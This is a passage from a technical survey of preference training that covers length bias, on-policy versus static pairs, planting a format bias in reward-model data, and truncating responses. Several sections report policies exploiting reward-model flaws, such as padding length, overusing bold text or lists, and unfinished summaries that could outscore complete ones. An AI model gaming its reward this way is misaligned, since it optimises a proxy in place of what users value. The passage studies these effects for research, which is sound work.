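| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

On-policy pairs were better only for Llama-3, the strongest of the five models at the start. Pythia-6.9B, from the same family as the policy in the length scenarios, did slightly worse with on-policy pairs. However, both of its results are very low, and they differ by only about two of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

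Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A weak model first needs diverse examples of good responses, because its own samples rarely include any. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality pairs, which its own samples can now supply. Zephyr's results fit this proposal. After a first round on static pairs, a second static round raised its win rate by only 3.0 points, while an on-policy round raised it by 12.5.

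Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the model's own responses with the static pairs using the preference model, then training on whichever set wins more often. This rule would have picked the better option for every model in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses. PairRM then preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, but training on static pairs led to a higher win rate, at 22.2% compared with 19.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. PairRM may therefore have preferred them partly for their length.

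Length also complicates the main results. Training on static pairs increased Zephyr's average response from 824 to 1,903 characters, while on-policy pairs increased it to only 1,278. The length-controlled win rate should correct for most of this difference, but some of the lead for static pairs may come from what the adjustment missed. Static pairs shortened Llama-3's responses, and its unadjusted win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9% while its length-controlled rate rose.

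These findings are consistent with the results from the length scenarios because the experiments compared different things. In Min Length, the static responses probably came from the reference policy, so fresh samples weren't compared with responses from a stronger model. Sun and colleagues compared a model's own responses with a collection from other, often better models. A weak model can also easily write a response slightly shorter than usual and improve from there, but it may never produce a good answer to a difficult question. The advantage of fresh samples in Min Length is therefore most relevant to tasks where the policy can improve in small steps.

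### Whether it matters who wrote the responses

On-policy pairs differ from static ones in quality and diversity as well as in source. To separate these factors, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. Llama-3's pairs raised the untrained Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). After a first round of training on static pairs, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, but Zephyr's own added more (12.5).

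*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, comes closer to replicating Tajwar and colleagues' claims. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own responses. When the same procedure used pairs written by another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. DPO on aya-3B's pairs still beat supervised training on aya-3B's responses, which agrees with the finding that a negative gradient helps offline training.

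*CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not. This comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because aya-3B is much smaller than EuroLLM-9B and may have written worse answers. The test with Llama-3's responses is more informative, since the outside responses there came from a stronger model. Neither study repeats the length scenarios, where the experimenter knows the true reward.

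*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a newer explanation for the benefit of fresh samples that does not depend on forward and reverse KL. In its analysis, coverage improves during training because each update makes good responses more common in the next batch. The paper proves that on-policy DPO converges quickly if its batches are large enough. In the worst case, an offline algorithm that samples only from the starting policy needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

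This fits the gradual progress possible in Min Length. In the runs by Tajwar and colleagues, however, a reward model labelled the new batches, so better coverage could help only if that model ranked the new responses correctly.

Fresh pairs also need new labels throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent calls to a human or AI judge can add considerable cost, so it generates one batch of responses from the model in advance and mixes it with existing data. The hours reported for the length scenarios are for runs with a judge that needs little compute, a reward model with 410 million parameters.

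## Experiments that isolate or plant a preference

The length scenarios test how well an algorithm reaches a length goal, but not how much length contributes to the gains from ordinary preference training. One way to measure that contribution is to replace the reward model with a formula for length and see how much of the gain remains. Researchers have also trained a model towards two conflicting lengths, and planted a small bias in otherwise ordinary data to see how far it spreads.

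### Training PPO on length alone

*A Long Way to Go* dates from 2023 and used LLaMA-7B, a model now several generations old. The researchers worked with three datasets.

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, labelled by people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses. A model wrote both responses under different instructions, such as a request for unhelpful output, and the instruction decides the label.

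For each dataset, they ran PPO once with a learned reward model and once with a reward computed only from length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when a response has $L$ tokens and falls evenly on either side. Like Mode Length, it ranks responses by their distance from a target length, but its target is longer than the model's usual response. The researchers set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An earlier version of *A Long Way to Go* gives 200 for Stack, but the starting model already averaged 203 tokens on that dataset and the trained model averaged 252, so 250 is probably correct.

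A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each method's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100; 50% | 203; 50% | 59; 50% |
| PPO with a learned reward | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
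| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |

Length-only PPO reproduced nearly all of standard PPO's gain over the starting model. The differences between the two methods' win rates are within the noise, since a win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. In direct comparisons, which appear only in the earlier version of the paper, length-only PPO won 48% of the time against standard PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, and 43% on Stack. The learned reward therefore helped on Stack, although the comparison with the starting model doesn't show this.

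Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that cannot fully explain length-only PPO's win rate. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty steers the model away from repetitive padding and towards more descriptive answers.

The training objective alone does not explain such a change. Its exact solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that here depends only on length, so the relative probabilities of same-length responses to the same prompt should stay the same. Any difference in quality must come from which prompts receive longer answers, or from PPO changing the model in ways the objective does not require.

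The final lengths on Stack are also hard to interpret because the evaluation stopped every response at 256 tokens. Standard PPO averaged 257, so nearly all of its responses must have reached the limit.

### How length gets into the reward

To measure how much of standard PPO's reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured the improvement within each band. A model that had only learned to write more would show no improvement within a band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure relies on few comparable responses, because lengths before and after training rarely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%.

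The reward models depended heavily on length. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward, and averaged it over prompts. They then discarded pairs from each dataset until the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount, with length differences grouped in steps of 10 tokens. This is stricter than requiring a mean length difference of zero.

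| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Standard reward model: correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced data: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Balanced data: correlation with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also nearly everything else the reward model had learned. The researchers did not use that model for PPO. On Stack, the balanced reward model led to responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and these beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

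The RLCD result could mean that length itself still affects the reward model's score. The reward model could also have learned to reward detail, which would favour longer responses even if length itself had no effect.

The reward model's behavior during training suggests that length is easy to learn. For most pairs, the model never scored the two responses very differently. When it did, it usually scored the longer one higher, including in most of the pairs it got confidently wrong. Adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the wrong question always loses, lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. Policies trained with these reward models still wrote longer responses than the starting model on all three datasets.

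Changing PPO helped less. The researchers tripled the weight of the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalised long responses, or left them out of training. Some of these runs failed to increase the reward. The rest ended with a lower proxy reward than standard PPO and longer responses than the starting model. Shorter answers were not always much worse, however. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO's.

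The effect also depended on what the labels measured. Scores from a reward model trained to judge harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, perhaps because refusals are short and often harmless. PPO with that model did not lengthen responses.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, later confirmed that preferred responses are often longer. They found this in all four collections they examined, with average gaps from 23 words in a processed version of UltraFeedback to 86 in comparisons from AlpacaEval. The earlier description of UltraFeedback as almost unbiased therefore needs qualifying. DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 164. Park and colleagues later reported the same effect.

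Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked down answers that merely repeated themselves, so a judge can favour long answers without rewarding length alone. In some newer datasets of on-policy pairs, the preferred response tends to be the shorter one, so preference training does not have to lengthen answers, as the balanced Stack run had already suggested.

None of these later studies repeated the length-only run, so its results still come from one small model, three datasets and a judge whose win rates were not corrected for length.

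### Two length targets at once

All of these experiments pull the model towards one goal. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs and the people selecting those outputs have different preferences. With a single preference, the model tends to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. One of the paper's tests uses length because anyone can check it exactly.

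The model was a small GPT-2-style network with six layers, and the task was to continue text. For a text $y$ with $L(y)$ words and a target of $T$ words, the reward is

$$R(y;T) = -|L(y) - T|$$

This is the Mode Length reward, but with two targets, $T_A$ and $T_B$. Falahati and colleagues kept $T_A$ fixed and moved $T_B$ to vary the distance between them.

The experiment began with a pool of 1,000 texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran for 20 rounds. Each round had four steps:

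1. Score every text in the pool against the targets.
2. Select 200 texts, using each target half the time. The chance of selecting a text is proportional to $\exp(R/0.5)$, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two candidates to many.
3. Fine-tune the model on the selected texts for two epochs (full passes through them).
4. Generate 200 new texts, filter them with the same rule and add the survivors to the pool.

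A text one word closer to the active target is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to be selected, and a text five words closer is about 22,000 times as likely.

Alternating between the targets differs from averaging the two rewards. Suppose the targets are 40 and 80 words, and the pool has texts of 40, 60 and 80 words. The average reward is −20 for all three, so averaging favors none of them. With alternating targets, the text that matches the current target wins almost every selection, so the 60-word text almost never wins.

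The accompanying theory makes this precise for a large pool drawn from the current model. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution in round $t$ and $q$ is the share of selections made with reward $r_1$, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = q\,\frac{w_1(x)}{\bar w_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{w_2(x)}{\bar w_2}$$

where $w_1 = \exp(r_1)$, $w_2 = \exp(r_2)$, and a bar marks the average under $p_t$. Under certain conditions, the model ends up dividing its outputs between the two high-reward regions. The further apart the regions are in reward, the closer their shares come to $q$ and $1-q$.

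Falahati and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the generated lengths:

$$H(L) = -\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\log p(\ell)$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the share of texts with $\ell$ words. Entropy is zero when every text has the same length. They found that entropy stayed higher over the rounds when the targets were further apart, and concluded that the model does not collapse to a compromise length.

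Entropy is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it does not depend on which lengths are common. A model that wrote only texts of exactly 40 or 80 words, equally often, would have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. One that spread its texts evenly over every length from 40 to 80 would have an entropy of about 3.7, although few of its texts would match either target. Moving two equally common groups of lengths further apart can add at most 0.69 to the entropy if each group keeps the same spread, so any larger rise would mean the model had become less precise.

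The share of texts near each target is more informative. Falahati and colleagues say that both groups still contained texts as the distance grew, which supports their interpretation.

The theory assumes that every candidate comes from the current model, but the procedure adds new texts to the pool with no stated removal of old ones. A Wikipedia text that happens to match a target could therefore be selected round after round, and some of the lasting diversity may come from the original human-written texts.

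The same paper reports a test closer to practical fine-tuning, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went through 30 rounds of selection for helpfulness, safety, or an equal mixture of the two. Selecting for only one goal improved the model on that goal and made it worse on the other. Selecting for the mixture kept both competitive and produced more varied wording. But all the language-model runs used supervised training on selected texts, so they provide little evidence about DPO or PPO, which also use a negative gradient.

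### Planting a format bias

Experiments with conflicting targets require control over every selection, but Zhang and colleagues changed only a small part of an ordinary dataset. They planted a preference for bold text or lists, so their results are only indirect evidence about length.

They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those containing the format under study. To make a biased pair, they took a response with bold text or a list, removed the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs plus a small number of biased ones. At 0.7%, the biased pairs numbered about 500 at most.

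For each format, they then tested the reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Dose of biased pairs | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

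Most of the effect appeared at the smallest dose for lists, but between 0.35% and 0.7% for bold text. At 0.7%, the preference for bold was about as strong as that of GPT-4 Turbo, which chose the bold version 89.5% of the time in a similar test. The 57.5% without any planted pairs suggests that removing examples of a format does not fully remove the preference, though with 200 test pairs it is only about two standard errors above 50%.

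Zhang and colleagues next used the biased reward models to train policies. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The trained policies used formatting more often than the starting model did, even when the reward model had been trained without planted pairs.

The online runs started from a model that used less formatting. Iterative DPO trained on three sets of 20,000 prompts, with new responses generated for each set. After the first set, it used bold text and lists about as often as offline DPO did after all 60,000 prompts, and it used them more often after further training. PPO also ended up more biased than offline DPO. The main comparison used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, a total above 1%. Other iterative DPO runs used smaller doses of 0.35% bold pairs or 0.7% list pairs.

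Fresh samples helped algorithms reach a rare length in Min Length, and here they probably helped the policy exploit a flaw in its reward model. As bold text becomes more common in the policy's samples, the reward model can favour it in more pairs. However, the iterative runs also replaced the reference policy after each set, which let the model drift further from its starting point and may explain some of their extra bias.

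Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-$n$ sampling also exploits the bias. This method leaves the policy unchanged and only chooses which of $n$ responses to return. If 10% of responses contain a list and the reward model always prefers lists, the best of eight responses will contain a list $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$ of the time.

### Sufficiency, diversity and dose

Planting a length preference would probably take a larger share of pairs than the format study needed for bold text. The researchers had removed every pair with bold text, so only the planted pairs carried information about it, and that information was consistent. Nearly every ordinary pair, however, already carries information about length. If longer and shorter responses win equally often, adding 0.7% more pairs in which the shorter one wins raises its share of wins only from 50% to about 50.3%. Still, a modest imbalance may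 be enough, since WebGPT's reward model relied heavily on length even though the longer response won just 55.7% of pairs.

The length-only reward experiment shows that a push towards longer answers can produce most of the measured gain, but not that standard PPO achieved its gain that way. Removing the length signal helps test this. On Stack, training with the balanced reward model produced better and shorter answers, so greater length was not necessary for improvement there.

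The two-target experiment measures whether a model can keep satisfying conflicting preferences. It tests for collapse to a single kind of answer, a collapse that Min Length does not penalise. It doesn't show how much length matters in real data, since the researchers chose length for convenience.

Of the three designs, only planting biased pairs measures how the effect changes with the amount of biased data. Repeating the experiment with length would be harder because shortening a response changes its content, whereas removing bold formatting leaves the words unchanged. The simplest way to shorten a response is to cut off the end, but that adds the abrupt endings that complicate Skew Length.

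## Experiments that cut responses short

If responses are cut short after the preference label was assigned, the cut can remove the text that decided the label. The algorithm is then trained on the label without the text it was based on.

Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil an egg, and a labeller compares two answers.

- Response A: "Boil the egg for ten minutes. Cool it under the tap. Then peel it."
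- Response B: "Lower the egg gently into boiling water and set a timer for ten minutes. Move it to iced water, which stops the cooking. To warm it up later, microwave it whole."

A whole egg can burst in a microwave, so the labeller prefers A. If preprocessing then removes the last sentence of each answer, what remains of B is more helpful than what remains of A, but it is still labelled as dispreferred. A reward model trained on this truncated pair learns to give advice about iced water a lower score. With the full texts, DPO would also lower the probability of that advice, because its loss covers every token, but it would lower the probability of the dangerous sentence too. With the truncated texts, it would lower the probability of the good advice without training against the dangerous sentence.

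A labeller who saw only the shortened answers would probably choose B. That label would be correct for the visible text but would give no information about the microwave. When length decides the label, as in Skew Length, which uses exponentially distributed cuts, relabelling takes one line of code. Relabelling human preferences means paying for every comparison again. The two main experiments on truncated preference data both kept the original labels.

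### Training on the first part of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of each response a model needs. They kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in both responses. The "40% truncated dataset" in their abstract is the one that keeps 40% of the tokens, not one that removes 40%.

They trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small instruction-tuned model, on preference pairs from Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. They later added SHP, in which people both wrote the responses and chose between them. The table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

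| Training data | Full responses | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Keeping half of each response did little harm on any dataset and seemed to help on RLHFlow. When only 25% was kept, losses ranged from 3 points on SHP to more than 10 on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

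Both headline improvements come from the reasoning category of RewardBench, which also covers chat, difficult chat and safety. Keeping half of each RLHFlow response raised reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7% and changed the other categories by at most 2.5 points. Keeping 40% of each Skywork response raised reasoning accuracy by 10.6 points but lowered chat accuracy by 10.3.

Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise, but a 24-point gain from deleting text suggests a more specific problem. The model trained on full RLHFlow responses may have learned a pattern that caused errors on reasoning pairs, though the paper does not identify one.

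Small differences in the totals deserve little weight. The plain average of Skywork's four categories falls from 75.9% to 75.2% at the 40% setting, although the reported total rises. No fixed weighting of the categories reproduces both the full and the 50% totals for UltraFeedback. The paper also gives only one figure per condition and does not estimate how much it would vary between training runs.

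A separate experiment cut responses to shorter lengths and trained a reward model for each of UltraFeedback's four labelling criteria. These figures are accuracies on UltraFeedback itself.

| Criterion | Full responses | 50% kept | 40% kept | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
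| Instruction following | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 64% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the drop at 10% is larger than it looks. The reward models' average accuracy falls from 38 points above chance to 20.5, a loss of nearly half their advantage over guessing.

### DPO on shortened responses

For DPO, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork pairs and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

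| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Full responses | 24.9% | 23.9% |
| 50% kept | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| 40% kept | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| 33% kept | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| 25% kept | 21.1% | 21.0% |

These results are a weak test of truncation because DPO on full responses gained only 3.5 points. With 805 prompts, sampling gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. The first three trained models are therefore indistinguishable, but training on a quarter of each response appears to have eliminated the gain.

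Qi and colleagues also measured how well the beginning of a response predicts its label. Without training on shortened data, they used an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute the implicit reward on the first part of each Skywork response, then checked whether the preferred response scored higher. Agreement with the labels rose as they included more text but was already high for short beginnings. They reported these accuracies only in a plot and found a similar pattern on SHP.

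### Do early tokens carry most of the signal?

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal separating good responses from bad ones is concentrated in the early tokens. If the signal were instead spread evenly, with every token adding a small, independent piece of evidence, the signal-to-noise ratio would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. A reward model that was 88% accurate on full responses would then be about 80% accurate on half of each response and 65% accurate on a tenth. The UltraFeedback averages were 88% and 70.5%, so the beginnings were more informative than an even spread would predict.

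However, quality may also be visible throughout a response. A writer who understands the question tends to write well from start to finish, so any part of the response might predict the label. Qi and colleagues kept only the beginnings. Training on the last half of each response would show whether the beginning is more informative or whether either half is enough.

Length is another possible explanation. The paper's formulas cut both responses at the same point, which would make them equally long, but the experiments keep a percentage of each. Proportional cutting shrinks the length gap without changing which response is longer. At the 40% setting, responses of 300 and 200 tokens become 120 and 80 tokens, and the first is still 1.5 times as long. A rule that always picks the longer response is therefore right as often at 25% as on the full data, apart from ties created by rounding.

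Some of the accuracy that remains after truncation could come from length instead of early content. The share could be substantial in datasets like WebGPT, whose reward model relied heavily on length. Length cannot explain all of it, because a reward model that relied only on length should lose little accuracy as the cuts get deeper. Qi and colleagues do not report how often the longer response won in their datasets, so the size of length's contribution is unknown.

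Their remaining evidence comes from generation. They measured the KL divergence between the DPO model and its reference model at each token, and it was high at the start of a response and then fell. They also let the DPO model write the first tokens and the reference model write the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models' probabilities at every token.

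The divergence may fall because the reference model, given the DPO model's careful opening, continues in the same manner. The fall therefore doesn't mean that later text is unimportant. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

### Cutting both responses to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET). It cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains on the equal-length pairs with an existing algorithm.

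Their motivation is that early tokens matter more than DPO's loss reflects. A model has little context when it starts a response, so its first tokens are the least certain, and an early mistake affects everything that follows. But DPO adds up every token's log-ratio with equal weight, so a few important tokens can have little effect on the total in a long response.

Cutting a response also discards whatever reward its remaining text would have earned. After $k$ tokens, the comparison between the preferred response $w$ and the dispreferred response $l$ should depend on

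$$\Big(\sum_{t\le k} r^w_t + V^w_{k+1}\Big) - \Big(\sum_{t\le k} r^l_t + V^l_{k+1}\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$ and $V_{k+1}$ is the reward that the best policy can expect from that point on. POET leaves out both $V$ terms. Xiao and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the two terms are about equal. The shorter response has already ended, so its $V$ is zero, and the rest of the longer response must therefore be worth about zero too. If the shorter response in the egg example had ended where the microwave advice began, this assumption would be wrong for that pair.

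To check the assumption, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete the fragments, and scored the completions with a separate reward model. The average quality gap between preferred and dispreferred fragments appeared early, grew with length and then levelled off. This supports the assumption on average, but the endings could still decide a minority of pairs.

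Xiao and colleagues therefore also checked individual pairs. They applied POET's cut, had a model complete the shortened response, and checked whether the completed response still ranked the same way against the pair's other response, which was left uncut. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The lowest figure was for UltraFeedback, where the remaining 8.6% would be about 5,200 of its 61,000 pairs. Xiao and colleagues think the 8.6% may overstate the problem, because the model that wrote the completions was unlike those that wrote the original responses.

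This check measures how a response is likely to continue from its beginning, whereas a labeller would compare only the two shortened texts. A new completion of B's first two sentences would probably not recommend the microwave, so the ranking might reverse. When a pair's ranking reverses, POET trains on a label that no longer matches the shortened responses.

### POET's results

Xiao and colleagues applied POET to DPO and to SimPO, a related method that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. They kept the training settings from earlier work on full responses, so extra tuning cannot explain POET's gains. Each table cell gives the result without POET and then with it. Lengths are for AlpacaEval responses, apparently in characters.

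| Model and algorithm | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, DPO | 13.9% → 29.5% | 11.2% → 22.1% | 11.2% → 14.6% | 1,513 → 1,442 |
| Llama-3-8B base, DPO | 16.9% → 28.4% | 14.4% → 21.4% | 18.6% → 25.5% | 1,644 → 1,403 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 65.9% → 70.4% | 63.3% → 58.2% | 36.3% → 29.1% | 1,998 → 1,615 |
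| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, DPO | 78.4% → 79.7% | 76.1% → 72.2% | 61.2% → 61.7% | 2,026 → 1,756 |
| Mistral-7B base, SimPO | 22.0% → 25.3% | 19.8% → 24.3% | 16.0% → 17.4% | 1,762 → 1,899 |
| Llama-3-8B base, SimPO | 28.0% → 33.8% | 25.3% → 32.3% | 13.5% → 14.8% | 1,777 → 1,964 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 68.1% → 70.1% | 62.4% → 57.9% | 29.9% → 25.7% | 1,805 → 1,609 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, SimPO | 78.5% → 80.1% | 73.7% → 74.5% | 58.6% → 61.6% | 1,854 → 1,860 |

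The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight comparisons. The largest gain, 15.6 points, is hard to dismiss because the unadjusted rate nearly doubled while the answers became slightly shorter. The base models generally gained more than the instruction-tuned ones, whose training pairs came from the models themselves.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are mixed. POET lowered the model's unadjusted win rate and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower unadjusted rates to judges that favour longer answers. The same bias may explain the drop on Arena-Hard, but shorter answers to technical problems may also omit something useful. On a collection of standard knowledge and reasoning tests, POET's effect on DPO ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.6.

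POET made DPO's answers shorter in every case. With SimPO, which already averages over tokens, answers became clearly shorter in only one case and longer in two. This fits the idea that DPO lengthens answers partly because its loss sums more terms for a longer response.

### Proportional and equal-length cuts compared

The two kinds of cut affect the same pair very differently.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Difference |
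|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 tokens | 200 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Proportional cut, 40% kept | 120 tokens | 80 tokens | 40 tokens |
| Equal-length cut | 200 tokens | 200 tokens | 0 tokens |

Only the equal-length cut removes the length difference, and it also tends to discard less text. If response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 203 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, the longer response in each pair loses about 68 of its 237 tokens on average. That is about 17% of all the text in the dataset, much less than in the mildest condition Qi and colleagues tested.

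In a Min Length dataset, a proportional cut would leave nearly every label correct, because the shorter response would stay shorter. An equal-length cut would make both responses in every pair the same length, removing the difference that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

Cutting both responses to the same length can still leave a sign of which one was longer. The shorter response keeps its end-of-sequence token, while the longer one stops without it. DPO then makes stopping at that point more likely when the shorter response is preferred and less likely when the longer one is. If longer responses are preferred more often, the model is still under some pressure to keep writing.

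POET's gains could come from its focus on the beginnings of responses or from equalising their lengths, and its experiments cannot separate the two. SamPO, which equalises token counts by sampling from the whole response, would be a useful comparison. Another would be to shorten both responses in each UltraFeedback pair by the same proportion, removing as much text overall as POET does.

### Unfinished summaries

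Some experiments also truncate responses without setting out to study truncation. In their reproduction of Reddit summarisation, Huang and colleagues always generate 53 tokens, the length of the longest reference summary. If the output includes an end-of-sequence token, the code replaces everything after it with padding. If it doesn't, the EOS trick gives the summary a fixed score of −1.

Without this rule, the score would depend on where the limit cut off the response. The code finds the first padding token and takes the score from the position before it, where the end token should be. In one example summary ending in "leave me alone?", the output was −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. If the limit had cut off the last three tokens, the score would have been −3.93, though the summary would have been nearly the same.

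However, a fixed score of −1 isn't always a penalty. For one Reddit post, their largest reward model gave the supervised model's complete summary a score of −3.4 and the human reference −1.7. If those scores are on the same scale as the fixed −1, an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either. A policy that writes poor summaries could then score higher by leaving them unfinished.

### What training libraries do with long examples

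Researchers may truncate their data unintentionally by using a library's default settings. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used *DPO Trainer* lists a default limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response combined. The trainer keeps the start of any longer sequence and discards the rest, unless the user raises the limit or turns it off.

When a 1,024-token limit covers the prompt and response together, the effect of truncation on a pair depends on the prompt's length. For example, responses of 300 and 700 tokens both fit after a 100-token prompt. After a 600-token prompt, the longer response is cut to 424 tokens, and after an 800-token prompt, both are cut to 224. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, no response text remains and the pair provides no training signal. The preference label stays the same in all four cases.

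When training with DPO, EasyDeL, another open training library, keeps the end of an overlong sequence by default. If that setting applies to the prompt and response together, it preserves a decisive final sentence but may remove the question. For reward models, both EasyDeL and Hugging Face's own reward trainer filter out sequences over 1,024 tokens by default instead of cutting them.

Filtering avoids outdated labels, but it can change the dataset's length balance. When weak models repeat themselves until they reach the generation limit, as some did in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, filtering may remove the pairs that would teach a model not to do this. If two groups train a reward model and a DPO model on the same published dataset, the pairs used for each model may differ.

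The Hugging Face trainer has two other settings related to length. One, taken from a method called LD-DPO and off by default, can exclude all tokens beyond the shorter response's length from the loss. This should have the same effect as POET, because a left-to-right model's probabilities for early tokens do not depend on later ones. The other sets the padding token, which defaults to the end-of-sequence token if the user has not defined one. Huang and colleagues warn against using the same token for both, but this prevents a model from learning to stop only if the code identifies padding by the token itself and not by its position.

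Hugging Face recommends turning off the length limit for models that process images, because truncation can remove image tokens and cause an error. Truncating ordinary text does not necessarily cause an error, so researchers may not notice it unless they count the examples that exceed the limit.

### Generation caps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, developers must either give a low score to a response that hits the generation cap or leave it out of the update. Hugging Face's library has a reward function that gives 0 to reasoning with partial answers but no final one, the same score as a wrong answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes the same scoring for truncated responses. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a problem, of which three are correct, three are wrong and four hit the cap. If the capped responses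 score 0, the average is 0.3, and an algorithm that subtracts the average discourages them as strongly as the wrong answers. This encourages the model to finish sooner, but it also penalizes reasoning that might have succeeded under a higher cap. If developers discard the capped responses, the average rises to 0.5 and wrong answers receive a stronger penalty, but the model gets no direct signal to finish within the limit.

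## How algorithms built to resist length bias are tested

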